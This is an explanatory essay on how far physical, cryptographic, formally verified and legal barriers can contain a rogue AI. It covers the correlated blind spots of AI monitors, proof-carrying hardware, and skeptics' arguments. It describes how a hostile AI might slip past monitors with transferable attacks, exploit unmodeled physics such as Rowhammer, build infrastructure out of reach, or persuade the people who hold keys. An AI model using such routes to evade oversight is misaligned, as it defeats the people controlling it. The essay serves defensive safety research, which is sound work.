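# Physical, mathematical and legal defenses against rogue AI, and how much they can carry

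## What a non-learned defense is, and why independence from AI models matters

A non-learned defense is a barrier that does not depend on the output of a trained model to work. Examples include ciphers, rules that require two signatures for a large bank transfer, and boiler relief valves, which open at a set pressure regardless of what any computer reports. These defenses matter to AI safety because many current plans for containing a dangerous AI system rely on other AI systems to guard it.

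A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues ends its developers and users did not authorize and resists correction. It would probably be a foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. The systems that guard against it are often foundation models too. A typical AI monitor is a language model that reads what another system proposes to do and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. If the monitor and the rogue AI were trained on similar data with similar methods, the monitor may overlook the same things as the rogue AI, which may be well placed to find out what they are. A non-learned defense, such as a valve or a cipher, does not have this weakness, or has it only indirectly, as when an AI model wrote its code. Researchers disagree widely about how much protection such defenses can provide against a capable AI.

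### Why two AI monitors can be worth little more than one

Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of a rogue AI's attempts to do something forbidden, and a second monitor also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the second monitor catches nine-tenths of what the first lets through, and the pair misses 1%. If they share every blind spot, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and the pair still misses 10%. In that case, replacing the second monitor with a barrier that also fails 10% of the time, but independently of the first monitor, would cut the total to 1%, even though the barrier is no more reliable than the monitor it replaced.

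Independence matters more as layers are added. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Real safeguards lie somewhere between. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from the theory of software reliability that covers the whole range. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that monitors A and B miss a given attempt x, and suppose that on any one attempt the two err by separate luck. Then, averaged over all attempts,

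P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The product, here 0.01, is the joint miss rate people compute when they assume independence. The covariance measures how much the same attempts are hard for both monitors. If the monitors share every blind spot, the covariance is 0.09, which brings the total back to 10%. The covariance is positive whenever the same underlying difficulty raises both miss rates, so even monitors built by separate teams with no contact will tend to fail together somewhat more often than independence predicts.

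Engineers call the extreme form of this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once from a shared cause. The industrial standards quoted in *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, exclude domino effects, in which one failure causes the next. According to *Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, common-cause failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy. They are rare, but *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can significantly affect the availability of safety systems in nuclear plants.

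Good evidence suggests that foundation models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It found too that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models whose answers resemble its own, even after accounting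 for those models' accuracy. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced.

A newer measurement, in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), comes close to the worked example. Yang tested four language models as judges, and a rule layer of 174 text patterns, on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a guard should block. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same bad action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The rule layer missed 13.4%, more than either of those judges. But the rule layer and one of those judges had a joint miss rate of only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

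Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, depending on the pair and on whether an escalation to a human counts as a catch. The rule layer plus one judge is equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different vendors gave no clear advantage. A layer's accuracy on its own also didn't predict how much it added to the other layers. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any trio of judges had missed.

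However, the rule layer missed 52.9% of the bad actions in one of the three collections, which covered a field the rules did not target, so its independence would be of little use there. Yang detected no link between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but could not establish statistically that they were independent. It is also unclear why the judges' misses overlap. Depending on the method, between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap came from cases that are simply hard, which may have nothing to do with shared training.

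Language models sometimes miss errors that a simple program can catch. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine language models whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. In the simplest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type where a delivery address belonged. A 20-line program that compared each value with a list of possible ones scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Telling the models what to check closed 61% of the gap, so most of the shortfall came from a missing procedure that a better prompt could supply. The models were old, up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the scores probably no longer hold. Two AI judges had also approved all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of the test, but a simple statistical check then found a bias that both had missed and that invalidated three of the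 findings.

The problem also reaches back to the methods developers use to make a model safe in the first place. Dung and Mai set seven such techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. On their analysis all three are exposed to the same five conditions:

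- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to feign good behavior.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, spoils its conduct generally.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

The two techniques that use several AI systems also fail if those systems collude.

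Techniques with different weaknesses exist, but they tend to be more expensive or reduce performance more. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly. Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. It is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, a method in which a human splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs. Their table marks the method as not prone to deception or collusion, but they describe it as prone to both in the text. The broad finding about the three cheap techniques does not depend on that entry. However, all seven techniques work on a model. The paper sets aside monitoring and governance, which it considers promising additions because they are importantly different, so its support for non-learned defenses is indirect.

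### Statistical and adversarial independence

People often confuse two senses in which a barrier can be independent of AI models. Statistical independence means the barrier's failures are unrelated to a model's failures across ordinary cases. Adversarial independence means knowledge of other models does not help an attacker defeat the barrier. Yang's figures are evidence only about statistical independence, because no attacker adapted to the guards during the tests.

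Two AI monitors might show unrelated misses on a test set, and a rogue AI could still search for an input that fools both. Without any insight into its own blind spots, it could try attacks on a copy of itself, keep those that succeed, and hope that they also work on the monitors. Ghanem lists such transferable attacks among the consequences of common model ancestry. Measurements of correlated error show that models' blind spots overlap, but the idea that a model can identify the shared ones remains a conjecture. This kind of search would not break a cipher, because experiments on language models cannot reveal a secret key.

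A defense can have adversarial independence and still be weak. Knowing how language models err does not help an attacker get past a filter that checks commands against a list of text patterns, but an attacker who has the list can write a command that matches none of them.

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that correlations describe accidental failures, while an intelligent adversary can make unrelated failures coincide. Two pumps that each break down independently on one day in a thousand will both be out on one day in a million, but a saboteur can disable both on the same morning. In the worked example, a rogue AI that has found one gap in the monitor and another in the barrier will use them together, so the 1% figure no longer applies. Yang accepts this objection and warns that a good score for independence does not protect against an attack aimed at the cases that every layer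 misses.

The objection is right about the probabilities. Independence still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a separate flaw for each barrier. If ten monitors share a blind spot, an attacker who finds it can get past all ten, and an eleventh with the same blind spot adds nothing. If a mechanical interlock sits behind a monitor, the wording that deceives the monitor has no effect on the interlock, so the attacker must find a different kind of flaw. If the interlock has none the attacker can exploit, the attack stops there, however many models it has fooled. But each added barrier only adds to the attacker's work, whereas it multiplies down the chance that every barrier fails by accident, and a fast and patient AI may be able to do the extra work. Against such an attacker, the difficulty of the hardest barrier matters more than the number of barriers.

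### What each defense takes for granted

Every security guarantee has a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In conventional systems, its parts behave predictably. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a processor setting that always prevents the machine from running stored data as a program. When an AI monitor decides what to allow, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base and the guarantee becomes probabilistic. A monitor that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can find and exploit those failures. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a provable defense on such a foundation. A non-learned defense keeps the model out of the trusted computing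 base, but it still depends on plenty of other hardware and software.

A non-learned defense also needs a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. An error in the specification can make several barriers fail together, because every barrier that follows it will fail on the same cases. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) shows this in software. It repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program, one that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and still made overlapping mistakes. In the new experiment, AI coding agents wrote 48 versions. Of a million test inputs, 429 caused two or more versions to fail together, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of those failures were traced to passages of the specification that were ambiguous or especially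 hard. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so partial correlation is not a reason to discard a second layer.

Ghanem argues that, for software in general, deterministic checks and mathematical proofs avoid a model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover, but no check against a specification can catch a mistake in the specification itself. The other defenses have comparable limits.

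Some terms in the table need a definition:

- An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside.
- Verified software is software that has undergone formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification. A proof checker, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic.
- A hardness assumption is an unproved belief that a mathematical problem takes infeasibly long to solve. Most cryptography rests on one.
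- Hardware isolation is the processor's and memory's separation of one program's data from another's.
- A side channel is a leak of information through timing, power, heat or another physical effect of computing.

| Defense | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Equipment stays below a set pressure, speed or dose | The part is sound, well sized and beyond the AI's reach |
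| Air gap | No data passes over a network | No person, portable drive or stray signal carries data across |
| Verified software | The program meets its specification on every input | The specification, the proof checker and the hardware are right |
| Cryptography | Nobody without the key can read or forge a message | The hardness assumption holds and the key stays secret |
| Hardware isolation | One program cannot read or alter another's data | The chip has no design flaw and no usable side channel |
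| Law and institutions | Certain acts need human approval or bring penalties | People enforce the rules, and the penalties deter someone |

Unlike the other defenses, law works only through the people who apply it, some of whom may ask an AI model for advice. The assumptions behind the other defenses have little to do with how a language model errs, but they are not all independent of one another. Verified software, cryptography and hardware isolation usually run on the same kinds of processor, so a single flaw in a widely used chip could undermine all three.

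## The view that proof and physics can carry most of the burden

Some researchers believe that non-learned defenses could be the main way to contain a dangerous AI, rather than just a backup for AI monitors. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can break a law of physics or make a false theorem true. If people could arrange things so that a catastrophe would require one or the other, the AI's capability and hostility would matter much less.

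The fullest statement of this view is *Provably safe systems*, by the physicist Tegmark and the computer scientist Omohundro (2023). They consider training AI models to follow human preferences valuable but inadequate, partly because people can use openly released models maliciously. Because an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, they would put barriers around the equipment that makes such actions possible, including DNA synthesizers, military drones and the chips that run AI. In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the goal as making harm impossible under the laws of physics, because merely trying to prevent it would not be enough against a superintelligent adversary.

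### How a proof would control a machine

The scheme has five components:

- A provably compliant system is any hardware, software or social system that provably meets a formal specification.
- Proof-carrying code is a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will meet a specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for simpler properties.
- A provable contract is a set of conditions that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. No court has to punish a breach, because the machine cannot carry out an action that breaks the contract.
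- Provably compliant hardware is equipment that operates under a provable contract.
- A provable meta-contract restricts how people can create or change other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

Suppose a company wants to run a month-long computation on 10,000 AI chips. The steps below combine mechanisms that Tegmark and Omohundro describe separately.

1. People write the specification. The program may use only those chips, must stop after 30 days and may send its results to only one address.
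2. An AI writes the program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A proof checker on the hardware goes through the proof. If any step is invalid, the program does not run. If the proof is valid, the operating system stores that result and does not need to check the same program again.
4. The contract on each chip checks the other conditions: the chip is at an approved site, the end date has not passed, and the chip holds a valid digital token.
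5. A regulator issues the tokens to the company, which distributes them to its chips. The tokens soon expire, so the regulator can stop the computation by issuing no more.
6. If the company wants 60 days instead of 30, it cannot simply edit the contract. The meta-contract determines who must approve the change, such as a majority of a licensing board.
7. If someone opens a chip to get around all this, sensors trigger the deletion of its cryptographic keys.

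An AI seeking extra computing power would therefore have to forge a signature, defeat the hardware or find an error in the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want similar checks at every stage of a dangerous plan. If terrorists used AI to design and release a virus, the design software, the data center, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

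The specification in this example is easy to write because it concerns chips, dates and addresses. It does not cover whether the results are safe, so the program could meet every condition and still send the company a design for a pathogen.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful programs people deploy under this scheme will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would then turn those algorithms into ordinary code with proofs. In a small example from his 2023 talk, Tegmark and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool extracted its method as a Python program. They proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. Addition is far simpler than what language models do. Tegmark (2025) conjectured in a later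 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger fraction of what they have learned, but he presented no test of this.

The chips in this plan are supposed to run only proven code, but developers have to train and run the unverified network before they can extract its knowledge. They could instead prove something narrower, such as that the program hosting the network sends data only to the verification tools. Safety at that stage would then depend on keeping the network isolated, because nobody would have proved anything about how the network itself behaves.

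### Why an untrusted AI could write the proof

The plan needs far more proofs than people could write. Its supporters would let AI write them, including AI that nobody trusts, because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark compares this to searching a haystack for a needle that anyone would recognize.

Finding a proof can be vastly harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible strings of length 100, but a checker has to read only the one it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that is written in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

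They also explain why AI might make the search manageable. If a proof of length 2n splits into two halves that an AI can find separately, the search covers 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates rather than 2²ⁿ. For a proof of 100 symbols, that is about 10¹⁵ instead of 10³⁰. This works only with a good guess at the halfway point. They hope language models can supply one by breaking problems into informal subgoals, as human programmers do.

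Easy proof checking greatly reduces the trusted computing base. People would have to trust the specification, the checker and the hardware, but they would not have to trust the AI or understand its program or proof. AI could write the code and the proof, but Tegmark and Omohundro would not let it write the checker.

Even a small proof checker relies on other software, which could be compromised. Omohundro's earlier essay, *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), recalls an attack described by Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it secretly inserts a back door even when the source code is provably correct. Omohundro answers that proof checkers are short enough for people to write and check directly for each type of machine, and that trust in larger systems can be built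 up from there.

This argument is convincing for the proof but does not extend to the specification. No 300-line program can determine whether a formal statement captures what people meant by it. So the benefit of easy checking depends on how much of safety people can express in statements they can read and judge.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is necessary. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it that a powerful AI may find. This reasoning is sound for a fixed mathematical description of the machine, but failing to find a proof does not mean that a system is dangerous. The proof may exist but be too long to find, or the specification may forbid harmless behavior. Even with a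 proof, the real machine may not match its description.

### Connecting the proof to the world

Many of the harms people worry about are events in the world, and a proof about a program's outputs does not by itself cover what those outputs cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, address this problem. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors, as are the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose a family of systems with three parts:

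- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

For a DNA synthesizer, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, the specification would set a limit on risk, and the verifier would check each sequence before the machine made it. Another example is a data center shared by many customers. Its specification covers legal limits on computing and protection against break-ins. Its world model includes secure hardware and the isolation of customers from one another, so the proof would assume that the isolation works.

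A guarantee does not have to be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Standardized tests are at level 2 and automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate, after a limited time, how much of the system it has covered.

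They also give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a million per step, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is about 99.9%. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it falls to about 37%. A long-running system therefore needs an extremely accurate model for its guarantee to be strong.

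An adversarial AI makes this harder. Omohundro warned in 2013 that theorems are only as good as the models behind them, and that a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for situations in which the model is wrong. The value of ε therefore has to hold for whatever actions the AI chooses, because an average over ordinary cases would be too optimistic. Omohundro concluded that designers should also give such systems goals that favor obeying the constraints, so even this early version of the view did not rely on proof alone.

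Dalrymple and colleagues concede that although engineers can write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, they may not be able to do so for systems that interact with people, economies or ecosystems. In that case, developers would have to learn the model from data or have an AI write it. A verifier that relies on a learned model is itself partly a learned defense, and it may inherit the blind spots described earlier. Developers could not build the model from physics alone either. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that they cannot deduce from physical laws.

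They suggest handling human behavior by listing in the model a range of things people might do and requiring safety under all of them, without predicting which will happen. This avoids false precision, but a very wide range could rule out almost any useful action.

Critics might say that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the defender's model has to cover every plan the attacker might try, while the attacker needs to predict only the results of one plan that works.

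Writing the specifications is another difficulty. Engineers routinely write them for tasks such as keeping a robot from colliding with things. But nobody knows how to write one that stops a chatbot from giving harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts and people disagree about borderline cases. Measurable substitutes for harm tend to fail once a powerful system optimizes against them, even if they track harm well in normal conditions, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep humans in charge of specifications, with AI assistance, and start with easy ones, such as a requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

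They list hardware problems as unsolved too. Nobody has a practical formal framework for provably compliant hardware, attackers can feed false data to sensors, and they can easily shut down a device that destroys its keys when someone tampers with it. Omohundro had already accepted that people can constrain physical systems only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory.

### Enforcing rules with signatures

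*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower proposal that avoids most of the modeling problem. It assumes that people can write adequate rules and focuses on whether an AI could get around them. The proposal places a small, predictable program between the AI and the machine it controls. This program checks every command and blocks or corrects any that break the rules. In a self-driving car, for instance, it might reduce a steering angle that is too sharp for the car's speed.

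Cryptography protects the rules. Officials sign them on an offline computer with a secret key that never leaves a security chip, and the program that enforces the rules loads only those with a valid signature. The system can require several officials to sign. When the controller starts up, another security chip checks that the operating system and the enforcing program are the signed versions.

Wang and colleagues assume that the AI has the worst possible intentions and knows every detail of the design, including the source code. This knowledge would not help it forge a signature without the key, provided the hardness assumption holds. They calculate that if eight billion people each used a 128-core processor to guess a 256-bit key, they would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years on average. Their term "infinite intelligence" therefore means complete knowledge but not unlimited computing power.

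They also assume that the AI and the machine run on separate devices, that the AI attacks only through software and networks, and that people can write rules that would prevent disaster if fully enforced. They then prove that every command leaving the program is acceptable. But they had already assumed that suitable rules would make every command acceptable, so the proof mainly shows that signatures ensure the right program and rules are loaded. It does not cover an AI that reaches the machine by another route.

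Wang and colleagues rely on the operating system to close that route by letting only the rule-enforcing program access the controls. The security chip can confirm that the operating system is the signed version, but that version may still have a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Their prototype uses Linux, so it has vastly more code that must be trusted than the 300-line proof checker in the argument from easy checking.

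In their main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes across grid maps. It succeeded 90% of the time on 3 × 3 maps but only 10% on 7 × 7 maps. When the program rejected illegal moves and asked for another attempt, success rose to 100% on every map size. They also confirmed that Linux would not load altered files or let another program open the controls. These results show that the enforcement mechanism works against mistakes and simple tampering, but no capable AI tried to defeat it.

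### What supporters have said since

Supporters have since moved toward software, where specifications are easier to write and the world model can be smaller. Tegmark now promotes "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI writes the code and the proof. Reported success rates range from 27% to 82%, depending on the programming language. His collaborators are using the approach to verify the messaging app Signal. He still argues that people should stop planning to deploy their most powerful neural networks directly.

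Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a research program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it would stop investing in specialized AI systems that would use the program's tools, because general AI had advanced faster than expected, and would expand the tools instead. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the new plan, which is to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. ARIA intends to demonstrate the toolkit in cybersecurity, according to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, which also announced Dalrymple's move from director to technical advisor.

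Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has changed his views more than the program has changed. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He has since turned to an approach based on moral realism, the idea that some moral claims are objectively true, which he discussed in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The case for relying mainly on proof assumes that AI may be hostile, and he now sees much less danger, though his lower estimate is not evidence that proof-based defenses fail.

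## The view that a capable AI goes around such defenses

Skeptics argue that a capable AI could get around a sound proof or a good cipher, because each protects only what it covers. The AI could exploit some part of the world that nobody modeled, or act through a person who holds a key. Skeptics rarely claim that it could break the proof or cipher itself. Their case consists of five arguments with different premises, so answering one does not answer the others.

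### Proofs about symbols, threats in the world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) criticizes in detail the proposals by Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple's group. Formal verification derives guarantees from complete rules about symbols. But the threats people most want to stop, such as engineered pathogens, depend on how bodies and societies behave, and nobody has complete rules for those. Dickson concludes that a proof can at best cover a rough approximation of what an AI does in the world over a short period.

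For example, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof did not cover the physical descent or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so on those figures perfect software would cut the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

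The gap is much wider for a pathogen. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require data about its starting state. By 2024, a years-long project at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

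Even a perfect proof would only cover a machine as described on paper, so the owner of a DNA synthesizer would still have to establish that the physical machine matches the description, down to the wiring. Dickson expects this to require continuous physical inspection. He also argues that if proofs that drones cannot crash were remotely practical, someone would already be selling them, because they would be worth a lot of money today.

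In the comments under the post, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. His most important reply is that a DNA synthesizer does not have to work out whether a sequence is harmful. It could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a governing body that has judged it safe. The proof would then be about the signature check, and nobody would have to simulate the human body. Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a far more ambitious plan than the one proposed.

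That complaint is only partly fair, because the DNA example from Dalrymple's group relies on a model that relates molecules to disease. The signature rule also leaves a committee to judge whether a sequence is harmful, and the committee has no exact model either and could sign a harmful sequence that looks harmless. Still, Dickson's argument is much weaker against a lock than against a guarantee about consequences.

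Omohundro also pointed to bridges, which engineers build safely by following tested design rules rather than simulating every atom. A proof could confirm that an AI's design follows those rules. One participant objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still succeed. Omohundro accepted that current practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants formal models that cover everything a defined class of attackers could do, which brings back much of the modeling problem that Dickson described.

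Dickson had also written that physics has no complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that known laws predict the result of every experiment at energies below about 10¹¹ electron volts, whereas chemical bonds involve less than 10. Critics in the discussion replied that having the equations is different from being able to calculate with them. Nobody, they said, could work out from quantum theory alone exactly how water freezes under pressure. Omohundro replied that a proof does not always need a simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can travel, however long it bounces. It is doubtful that a similarly convenient rule exists for a cell or a society.

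As for the missing market, Omohundro conceded that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult. He said they are rare mostly because testing works well when errors are accidental and programmers can fix them later, and that AI attackers would change this. Another participant mentioned ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers had partly verified by 2015. The proof assumes that planes respond correctly and have no mechanical faults, so it shows both what is possible and what Dickson means by an approximation.

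Some defenders replied that the proposals allow a bound on the probability of harm and do not require certainty. Dickson answered that even a 1% bound on the chance of producing a bioweapon would be of little use when attackers are looking for those failures. He accepts that AI will help find proofs, but he expects it to transform modeling and specification only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Theorem provers have improved since 2024, but this does not settle the dispute, because his doubts are about modeling and specification.

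### The science the proposals would need

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds draws on his background in software testing. He has maintained Hypothesis, an open-source tool that about a million developers use to search Python programs for errors. He sees substantial difficulties in the gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the code, and between the code and reality.

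Some people hope to prove things about a neural network directly. Hatfield-Dodds considers this intractable, because even a small model contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those numbers as exact makes the mathematics easier, but computers round them, so the conclusions may not apply to the program that runs. Tegmark in effect concedes the difficulty, since he plans to verify code extracted from the network instead of the network itself. He called his own demonstration with addition a toy example.

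Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He says that a DNA synthesizer able to prove its products safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and roughly estimates that 40% of the RNA in humans is still unknown.

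But moving a problem helps if that makes it easier to solve. A rule that a chip must stop without a valid token requires a model of the chip, its clock and its keys, and engineers understand all three far better than they understand human RNA. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism applies mainly to guarantees that depend on biology or human behavior.

His other objection would hold even if the science were easy. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but says it cannot replace work on AI safety. Secure software removes weaknesses that an AI could exploit but does not change what the AI is trying to do. A bank's software can be free of bugs and still carry out a fraudulent transfer that a deceived manager has authorized. Omohundro would probably not object, since he told a participant in the discussion of Dickson's post that his focus was on protecting infrastructure from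 AI attacks. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be one of several approaches and objects to exaggerated claims for it.

### Routes the defender does not know about

The designers of a barrier can block only the routes they think of. An attacker who knows facts they don't may have a route they wouldn't recognize even if they saw it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. (Arbital is a reference site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, helped to found.) Its example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner because they lack the facts that explain why it works.

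The argument also depends on an AI being able to get that far ahead of people. The essay *The Problem* cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that machines can overtake humans quickly. The program learned the board game Go without access to human games, and within three days it was vastly better than any human player.

Systems with few possible routes are a good test of the argument because a defender can check every route. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements of the board. A player who has worked through them cannot lose, however intelligent the opponent. Go also has simple, fixed rules, but far too many positions to check. AlphaGo Zero became unbeatable for humans without breaking a rule or exploiting unknown physics. So fixed rules protect a defender only if the defender has also covered every position that matters.

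A proof can rule out attacks without listing them. If a theorem establishes that a program never sends out its key, it holds for every input, including those that only a superintelligence would think to try. Some physical barriers also work against methods nobody foresaw. Someone in the Middle Ages who controlled an air conditioner's only source of power could have stopped it without knowing what it was.

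But a real device is never just a formal game. Arbital makes this point about all computers, since each one sits inside a far more complicated world. Omohundro himself gave the example of an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells. This can flip bits in neighboring cells, which the program can use to extract cryptographic keys. A proof that assumes memory works perfectly does not rule out such an attack.

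Rowhammer depends on an overlooked consequence of known physics. If Omohundro is right about how well physicists understand ordinary conditions, most surprises will be of this kind, because exploiting unknown laws would probably take equipment like the 27-kilometer Large Hadron Collider. The argument is therefore weaker for a simple valve than for a modern processor, since engineers can search the valve much more thoroughly for overlooked effects.

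An AI might also go around every barrier by a route people can easily imagine. One participant suggested to Omohundro that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure underground or in space, beyond the reach of any verified machine. Omohundro called this a potentially huge problem. His long-term design requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that infrastructure is in place to be the most dangerous.

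The main weakness of the argument from unknown routes is that it gives no way to estimate how likely such a route is. It applies equally to a relief valve and a laptop, and a barrier's good record cannot count against it, because the next attacker might be smarter. The argument is a good reason to distrust claims of certainty, but even a very intelligent attacker can only find routes that exist, and some barriers may have none that it could use.

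### The people who hold the keys

Most of these defenses let someone make exceptions. Officials sign the rules that a controller enforces, a board approves changes to a contract, and an operator can carry a drive across an air gap. If an AI can persuade those people, it does not have to defeat the mathematics.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human assigned to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an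 AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after coaching that had them practice against the AI and showed them what it would have written in their place. The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale.

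| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. This matters for custodians, who would presumably start out opposed to an improper request.

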